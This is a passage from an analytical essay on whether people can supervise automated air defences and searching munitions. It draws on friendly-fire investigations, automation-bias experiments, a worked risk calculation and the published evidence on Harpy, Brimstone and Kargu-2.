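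Patriot's operators can abort a missile in flight, so there was still a chance to stop the engagement after launch. An Army board thought that the director had enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this unfair hindsight, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do and he doubts that they knew they had hit an aircraft. He is probably right that the director should not be blamed, but the board's view, if correct, is more troubling for human supervision. It would mean that a trained officer had both the information and the abort control and still did not use them.

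### The Gettysburg and later incidents

The best recent evidence comes from the US cruiser Gettysburg, which shot down an F/A-18F from the carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea in December 2024. The Navy released its investigation a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser was defending the carrier's group after a Houthi drone and missile attack, and its crew mistook returning jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The captain decided to fire, so a person was in the loop, although published accounts of the investigation do not include the Aegis mode in use.

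This time the machine's information was wrong as well. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship's displays tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The friend-or-foe equipment had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. TWZ adds that the sailors on watch did not know the friend-or-foe equipment was faulty. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

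The Gettysburg launched one missile at each of two friendly jets within about a minute. The two airmen in the first jet ejected just before the missile reached it. The pilot of the other jet lit his afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind him. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Even so, the battle watch captain, who could have ordered a halt, took almost five minutes to tell anyone to hold or cease fire. The crew also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

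Even the second launch came well before any order to stop, although Scharre and Horowitz thought a supervisor might still prevent later mistakes of this kind. Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. A veto that passes through several people on a radio circuit is unlikely to be fast enough to save the second aircraft targeted in a salvo.

Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that sailors across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), and found that the crew had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's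 *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), stresses a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a superior may be wrong. The cruiser had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting.

Sprenger (2024), in *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*, reported another such mistake in the Red Sea, in which a German warship fired two interceptors at an American MQ-9 drone and both missed.

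The largest friendly-fire loss of 2026 came on 2 March, during the war with Iran, when three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. The first official statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* then reported that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. If they are right, as seems probable, the incident has no bearing on automatic modes. Neither government seems to have published its findings.

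### Why Patriot crews did not intervene

Hawley traces the Patriot shootings to decisions the Army made decades earlier. Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hardly anything friendly flies there, and in a nuclear war a false shot would have mattered little. Patriot works in lower, busier airspace, where its rules were what Hawley calls "brittle," meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Early guidance therefore told crews not to use the automatic mode.

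In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of the engagement. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses, and the Army came away confident. It then cut its crews' training and experience. Hawley argued for caution at the time and wrote a paper in 1992 on the known problems of automation. More than a decade later, one of the Army's lead investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

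Vigilance was one of those problems. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how crews could be alert at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people cannot do this dependably. A supervisor with little to do loses track of the situation, notices trouble late and then needs time to work out what is going on. The times in the table above are for a supervisor who already understands the situation, which is often not the case in Hawley's account.

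Crews' trust in Patriot made this worse. The Army taught them to trust the system without question, and long periods without a failure encouraged them to skip checks. Their training consisted largely of rote drills, so they, like the software, handled unfamiliar situations poorly. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated weapon, whatever its official mode. He adds that some officials thought "positive human control" required little more than "a warm body" at the console.

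Patriot's design also gave operators few ways to act on what they did know. Its automatic mode has few points at which a person can influence one engagement without shutting down the rest. An operator who doubts a single track during a missile attack therefore has to weigh that doubt against leaving the battery undefended.

Hawley thinks automatic modes are clearly necessary against a mass of ballistic missiles, when an operator who trusts the machine too little can be as dangerous as one who trusts it too much. His account is personal, written after the Army had ignored his warnings, and he admits that his field is bad at predicting when accidents will happen or how many there will be. But the 1992 paper makes it hard to dismiss his criticism as hindsight.

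### Whether the problem goes beyond Patriot

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) looked beyond Patriot, whose owner might simply have been unusually careless, to air defences more widely. It catalogued the automated features of 28 systems from around the world and studied how people and machines interacted in four systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft. The cases were Iran Air 655, the Patriot shootings, the Malaysia Airlines flight shot down over Ukraine in 2014, and the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down near Tehran in 2020.

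Bode and Watts found that as armed forces handed more tasks to machines, operators commonly went from actively controlling the weapon to passively supervising it, and ended up with roles that were "minimal but impossibly complex". Each step seemed small, but together they made a weak form of control look normal. Bode and Watts call this an unspoken norm and worry that it will undercut any treaty requiring meaningful human control.

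They set three conditions, besides the ability to abort, for an operator to have real control over a particular shot. The operator must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, understand the situation outside, and be able to question the machine's choice. In each of the cases, one of these conditions seems to have been missing. The tactical director in 2003 did not know, or did not remember, that "ready" meant "fire". The Gettysburg's captain had lost track of which aircraft were still in the air. Patriot crews before 2003 had learned not to question the system at all.

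The study cannot show how often supervision fails. Bode and Watts chose their four cases because something had gone wrong, and successful vetoes rarely make the news. They also published the report with Drone Wars UK, a campaigning organisation, and they favour new law. These limits don't undermine their description of how the failures happened, but they leave open whether four disasters in more than 30 years is a good or poor record for such widely used weapons.

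### What experiments show about automation bias

Experiments can measure how often people miss a machine's errors, which accident reports cannot, because researchers know how often the machine was wrong. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a classic experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flight task, some with a computer that flagged problems and some without. Students with the computer caught 59 per cent of the problems it failed to flag, while students without it caught 97 per cent. When the computer recommended the wrong action, students followed it about two thirds of the time, even though other instruments that they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

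A gap of 38 percentage points is very large, but these were students in a laboratory with nothing at stake. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested a task closer to air defence. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and gave them advice that supposedly came from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. How people used the advice also depended on how hard the task was and how competent the researchers said the adviser was.

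This suggests that a short course on AI could make operators more trusting without improving their judgment. However, the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and they had not sat through minutes of boredom or faced an incoming missile. Both experiments support Hawley's explanation of the Patriot failures, but neither gives a rate that a navy could apply to its own crews.

### Better displays, longer training and rules on automatic mode

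Defenders of supervision can reply that every failure above had a fixable cause, and some did. After Iran Air 655, investigators recommended changes to the Aegis displays because the crew had to look for the aircraft's altitude on a separate small screen. After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy discovered that the ship's problem with friend-or-foe signals affected other ships too. It spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and began 15 training initiatives, according to TWZ.

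A better display helps most when the ship already has the right information, as the Vincennes did, and less when data are missing. For the Gettysburg, the most useful change might have been a plain warning that the friend-or-foe equipment was not working. A captain who knew that the label "unknown" meant very little would have had a reason to wait.

Training has a weaker record. The Army now teaches Patriot operators that the system can be wrong and how to query its classifications, and it has added another layer of oversight to engagement decisions. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not substantially longer, that soldiers still moved on before they became expert, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. In their 2010 research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts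 as well as beginners and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Bode and Watts also call stringent training necessary but "not a panacea". Practice against a machine that is sometimes wrong probably reduces errors, but policy cannot rely on it to eliminate them.

Rules on when to switch on automatic mode are more promising because they do not rely on anyone staying alert. A navy could, for instance, allow automatic fire only at objects flying faster than 400 metres per second. Fighters returning to a carrier normally fly below the speed of sound, so a crew would have to approve any shot at them. The rule would weaken defence against subsonic missiles, because the crew would have to approve those shots too, with about 51 seconds for one missile and much less in a mass attack.

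Such a rule might not have saved the F-18, because Patriot fired at a ballistic missile track that was only radar interference, and a false track of that kind could easily pass a speed test. The rule would work better if it also required a second sensor to confirm the track when there was time. After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without permission, even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but Hawley points out that it was also effectively out of the fight, since getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive. No more ballistic missiles came, which he attributes to luck.

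### Records that would settle the question

The public evidence comes mostly from disasters, so it is a poor guide to how often supervisors succeed. Armed forces could answer much of this question from logs that their systems may already keep. For each engagement, an investigator would need the mode in use, the computer's classification, the condition of the identification equipment, and the times when the crew saw a warning and gave an order. Near misses and correct vetoes matter as much as losses, as do cases in which the crew wrongly stopped the weapon and let a real threat through.

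The logs would have to come from the machines, not from memory. After Danish soldiers fired at a supposed drone on 28 September 2025, the army said that an airliner had passed about 10 minutes earlier. Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri* reports that witnesses disputed this, and that the army conceded in a revised report that the shots and the airliner's passage may have overlapped. The Navy has published a 152-page investigation of the Gettysburg case but heavily redacted it, including many of the conclusions.

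Staged errors would be an even better test. A trainer could insert friendly aircraft with missile-like tracks into exercises without warning, late in a long watch, and count how many of the resulting engagements the crew stopped before launch. If a crew stopped all of 30 such errors, the trainer could be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about one in 10. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100, the crew would have to stop all of about 300.

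## Whether a commander can foresee what a searching weapon will hit

If nobody can reliably stop a weapon after launch, the decision to launch it matters most. The case for control before launch depends on whether the commander can foresee roughly what the weapon will do. That is fairly easy with Phalanx and much harder with a weapon that flies off to search an area.

### What the commander controls

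Amoroso and Tamburrini use Himmelreich's definition of control to defend their strict default, but Himmelreich (2019) developed it in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* to show that someone can be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. Under this definition, a commander controls an outcome if her order would bring it about even in slightly different circumstances and it would not occur without the order.

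Suppose a commander orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular enemy compound at a set time. The weapon will bomb the compound only if she gives the order, so she controls that outcome. Suppose she instead orders it to patrol a large region without radio contact and attack legitimate targets, and it destroys one. If events had gone slightly differently, it would have found another target or none, so she controls whether it might hit something but not whether it hits this target.

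Himmelreich thinks this limited control is enough to make the commander answerable. He compares her to a killer who has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him. Similarly, the commander must answer for the risk she took, and she is blameworthy if she was reckless or negligent.

The argument that a commander controls the risk of a searching weapon is a good reply to the claim that nobody is responsible for a machine's mistakes, but it does not help her decide whether to launch. She would control the risk in the same sense if she sent the weapon over a crowded city.

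Himmelreich also considers the objection that the commander could not have foreseen the mistake. He replies that anyone can foresee that a weapon may confuse its targets, and that armed forces will test such weapons and tell commanders how likely they are to malfunction. But she can know that a mistake is possible without knowing whether the chance is one in five or one in 400. Tests can help her estimate it by showing how often a weapon attacks a tractor that testers put in front of it, but they cannot show how many tractors will cross the search area tonight.

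Arandjelović's *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’* quotes Burri's argument that autonomous weapons need not be sophisticated moral thinkers. A conscientious commander can deploy them only in contexts where they can identify "sufficient conditions for the morally permissible infliction of lethal harm".

To follow this advice, a commander has to know what the weapon reacts to and whether that is a good enough reason to attack in that place. A military radar signal is probably enough in an empty desert, but not on a populated coast.

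Arandjelović finds Burri's restriction unnecessarily limiting. He argues that people's moral judgements are inconsistent too, so critics demand more of machines than of soldiers. His argument may hold for moral reasoning, but the restriction also addresses missing information. A soldier who reaches a radar can see any houses beside it, whereas a Harpy cannot detect them.

### How risk grows with search time

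The following example is illustrative, and its numbers do not describe any real weapon. A commander sends a drone to hunt armoured vehicles in a farming district. Protected objects that match its target profile, such as large tractors, enter the search area at an average rate of 0.05 an hour, or one every 20 hours. The drone attacks each one with a probability of 0.5. The expected number of wrong attacks in a nine-hour search is

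0.05 × 0.5 × 9 = 0.225.

If the tractors arrive independently of one another, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − e^(−0.225), or about 20 per cent. In a six-minute search, the expected number of wrong attacks is 0.0025, so the chance of at least one is about 0.25 per cent.

Each limit a commander can set changes a different part of this calculation. The table varies one factor at a time and assumes that traffic is spread evenly over the area.

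| Limit | What it changes | Chance of at least one wrong attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 20% |
| Search for six minutes | Hours of search | 0.25% |
| Search a quarter of the area | Rate at which tractors enter | 5.5% |
| Require a second sensor to agree, which halves mistaken matches | Probability of attacking each tractor | 11% |
| Add an operator who stops three in four wrong attacks | Share of wrong attacks that go ahead | 5.5% |
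| Allow only one attack | Maximum number of wrong attacks | 20% |
| Fit a smaller warhead | Harm from each wrong attack | 20% |

A shorter search hardly reduces the risk from a tractor that is already in the area at launch, because the drone may see it in the first minute. If the commander's photographs missed such a tractor in one launch out of 50, this would add about one percentage point to the risk. That is four times the risk from new arrivals during a six-minute search, so recent photographs matter more than cutting the search to three minutes.

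### What a time limit does not improve

The calculation so far leaves out genuine targets. Suppose the drone has one warhead and would find and attack armoured vehicles at a rate of 0.2 an hour. Over nine hours, it has about a 77 per cent chance of hitting an armoured vehicle, a 10 per cent chance of hitting a tractor, and a 13 per cent chance of finding nothing. Over six minutes, it has about a 2 per cent chance of hitting an armoured vehicle and a 0.25 per cent chance of hitting a tractor.

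A time limit makes each launch safer, but it does not by itself improve the ratio of right attacks to wrong ones. One attack in nine is wrong in both the six-minute search and the long one. A commander would need about 39 six-minute searches to get as many genuine hits as one long search, and together they would pose the same risk to tractors.

The ratio of right to wrong attacks improves if the commander launches when she has good reason to think the targets are there. If a reconnaissance drone has just filmed six tanks on a road, a six-minute search might have an 80 per cent chance of hitting one. The weapon would then make more than 300 right attacks for each wrong one. A short search is therefore most useful when it follows recent information.

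### Knowing the rate

A commander would rarely know that tractors enter the area at a rate of 0.05 an hour. If she watched for 10 hours and saw none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 an hour, at a 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, and with no genuine targets present, a nine-hour search would have a 74 per cent chance of a wrong attack, and a six-minute search would have a 1.5 per cent chance. She would have to watch for about 60 hours without seeing a tractor to be equally confident that the rate was below 0.05.

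The rate can also change during the search. If shelling starts nearby, farmers may drive away in whatever they own, and a figure from the previous evening would be useless. An enemy could also steer civilian traffic through the area. A short search limits the damage from a bad estimate because it leaves less time for conditions to change.

A high risk of a wrong attack does not always mean that the commander should use something else. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that refusing AI where it could reasonably reduce civilian harm may also leave a commander with "dirty hands". If the alternative is to shell the whole district, a searching drone might well kill fewer farmers. But to compare the two, the commander needs an estimate of the harm the drone would do, and a weapon without a record gives her little basis for one.

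### Harpy: long service, little published evidence

The tractor example does not fit Harpy very well, because Harpy reacts to radar signals, which few civilian objects produce. The analyst Zak Kallenborn says that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack (The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case hosted by the ICRC). The more likely mistake is hitting a real military radar with civilians beside it, which a better sensor for radar signals would not prevent.

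Harpy is also designed to search for a long time. Crews often switch their radars off because the signal gives away their position, and a weapon that can wait is more likely to be overhead when the radars come back on.

There is little published evidence of the Harpy's use in combat. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) lists a Harpy among weapons transferred to the Tripoli government's side in breach of the arms embargo. The entry dates from April 2020 and does not name the state responsible. It shows that the weapon was in Libya, but not that anyone launched it.

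The combat use of Harop, the related Israeli weapon with an operator mode, is easier to trace. Azerbaijan used it against Armenian forces in 2020, and Pakistan said in May 2025 that it had shot down Harops launched by India. But a wreck does not show whether an operator was watching. Harpy's manufacturer has given conflicting accounts of whether a person stays in the loop.

There seems to be no public record of a Harpy killing civilians. But there is also no public record of how many have been launched, over what areas and for how long, so we can infer almost nothing about the risk from the lack of recorded deaths.

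### Brimstone: a search mode that did not fit the war

Brimstone is better evidence about foresight, because an air force that had the search mode asked for something else. CSIS, a Washington think tank, dates the missile's entry into service to 2005, and the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* dates the Royal Air Force's first operational use of it to 2009.

In between, Britain's Ministry of Defence used its procedure for urgent needs to order a version with laser guidance as well as radar. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reports that the original radar seeker was incompatible with the rules of engagement for the conflicts of the time.

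The reasons for the decision do not seem to be public, but the example above suggests a plausible one. Brimstone's designers intended it for use against Cold War armoured formations, where most vehicles in the search area would have been military. In Afghanistan the Taliban had practically no tanks, and civilian traffic shared the roads with fighters. Even if the missile recognised tanks equally well in both settings and rarely mistook a lorry for one, mistakes could have made up a much larger share of its hits in Afghanistan, because there were so few real tanks to find.

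MBDA's *Brimstone* (2018), a brochure from the missile's manufacturer, still lists a fire-and-forget mode, along with an "operator-in-the-loop" capability for restrictive rules of engagement. A Precision Strike Association (2006) briefing lists the attack settings as the target's position, the points at which to start and stop searching, self-destruction and the attack mode. These settings cover area and time quite well, but the crew cannot learn from them how many lorries are in the search area.

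### Kargu-2 in Libya

The UN panel's report contains the best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has hunted people. The panel says that in 2020, during the Tripoli government's offensive against Khalifa Haftar's forces, unmanned aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. The panel adds that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

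Each of these statements is weaker than it sounds. The word "or" leaves open which weapon made any particular attack, and the same sentence describes the weapons as engaging the troops "remotely". A drone programmed to be able to attack without a link did not necessarily do so. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) notes that the panel did not specify whether anyone was killed.

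Some later accounts dropped these qualifications. Hayir, in *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy* (2022), writes that the panel cited Kargu as the first lethal autonomous weapon to have launched "a fully autonomous attack", which is a stronger claim than the panel made.

Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, a French analysis, notes that fighting and the pandemic kept the panel's members mostly away from the scene, so they relied on testimony and social media. It argues that without equipment to intercept radio signals, it is hard to see how anyone could tell that the drones were flying without an operator.

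Experts in Rešlová's case disagree about how to read the report. Kallenborn thinks it "heavily implies" autonomous attacks. Jack McDonald, who lectures on war at King's College London, accepts that Kargu-2 can be used autonomously but says we do not know whether it was. He adds that howitzers and missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to one weapon.

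STM, the manufacturer of Kargu-2, advertised software that used machine learning against "stationary or mobile targets (i.e. vehicle, person etc.)". After the panel's report, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, STM denied that the drone had attacked targets autonomously in Libya. It had a commercial reason to make the first claim and a political reason to make the second, so neither settles whether such attacks took place. The evidence does support the claims that Kargu-2 was in Libya and that STM sold it as able to recognise people.

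### Drones in the wars of 2025 and 2026

The best-established kind of autonomy in recent wars is guidance over the last stretch to a target that an operator has marked. The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, a 2026 Reuters report, says that armed forces have used "semi-autonomous" weapons with AI in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. That term normally means a person chose the target. The report names no weapon or strike and does not mention the Gulf, so it does not establish whether a drone chose its own target in any of these wars.

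In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency made a stronger claim, that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. It also published details of the drone's computer. Ukraine had wreckage to examine, so its description of the hardware is probably reliable. But it also had an interest in publicising Russian methods, and although a powerful computer shows what a drone might do, it does not show whether the drone or a person chose the target on a given day.

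Ukrainian and other manufacturers make similar claims for their own products, and a video of a successful strike does not prove them. Kallenborn writes that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Armed forces may already have used drones that search for their own targets in several wars, but outsiders would need the operator's records or the drone's data to confirm this for any particular strike.

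### Why searching weapons stayed rare

Many countries had built vehicle protection systems by 2014, but Scharre knew of only one wide-area weapon in use, Harpy, that loitered, searched and attacked by itself. Harpy's technology was several decades old and not especially sophisticated, so a lack of technical means cannot explain why such weapons were rarer.

The arithmetic above suggests part of the explanation. A searching weapon is most useful when the commander doesn't know where the target is, which is also when she knows least about what else is there. If she has recent information and a short search will do, she can often send an ordinary guided weapon to the same place. Without that information, she needs a long search, and risks both hitting the wrong object and wasting an expensive weapon. American leaders gave up LOCAAS, their small searching missile, because of the risk that it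 would hit the wrong object.

Radar sites were an exception because their signals are distinctive and their crews can hide the radars by switching them off. For most other targets, armed forces with control of the air could send a pilot or keep an operator on a radio link, which worked better than a longer search would have.

Jamming has weakened that last reason. The UN panel reports that a Turkish system called Koral neutralised the armed and reconnaissance drones of Haftar's side in Libya, while Haftar's opponents had munitions that supposedly needed no link to an operator. In Ukraine, both armies jam heavily. Small drones are also cheap enough to lose, so a commander may accept many searches that find nothing.

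This makes searching weapons more attractive without making their results easier to foresee. Jamming cuts off the operator who might have stopped three wrong attacks in four. It can also interfere with satellite navigation, and a drone that is wrong about its own position may search outside the area its commander chose, so supervision and the limit on area could both fail at once.

Jamming does not always lead to autonomous searching. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. Drones that guide themselves over the last stretch need a link only until the operator marks the target. In both cases a person still chooses the target, and these methods probably cover many of the attacks for which a jammed army would otherwise want a searching drone. They work less well against targets beyond the reach of the cable or any working link, where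 the pressure to let drones search is strongest.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Trials can measure how often a weapon attacks the wrong kind of object. Testers would have to show it buses, tractors, ambulances and damaged vehicles in snow, dust and good weather, and publish how often it attacked each. The vehicles should include types that its developers did not use in training. The commander's estimate depends equally on the local traffic, which these trials would not measure.

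A better trial would fly the recognition software on unarmed reconnaissance drones over real search areas. The software would record every object it would have attacked, and people would check the images afterwards. Mistakes would put nobody at risk, and the trial would measure recognition and local traffic together. If the drones flew 120 hours without a wrong choice, the army could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 0.025 an hour, the rate in the example. Ten drones could do this in 12 hours. The drones would need to fly 1,200 hours without error to show a rate 10 times lower, at which a nine-hour search would carry about a 2 per cent risk of a wrong choice.

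The result would hold only for that software in that kind of place and season. An army that retrained its software every two weeks would have to repeat much of the trial, and farm traffic in August is a poor guide to traffic in January. But a commander would still learn much more from a rough figure obtained in the same district than from a brochure.

Combat records could then show whether the estimates were accurate. For each launch, investigators would need the weapon's mode, the search area, the time limit, what the commander knew and how old that information was. They would also need the seeker's last images, which the weapon would have to transmit before it destroyed itself. Jamming makes this difficult. The records should include launches in which the weapon found no target. They would be most useful alongside comparable records for artillery and operator-guided drones in the same district,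 because a commander has to choose between those and the searching weapon.
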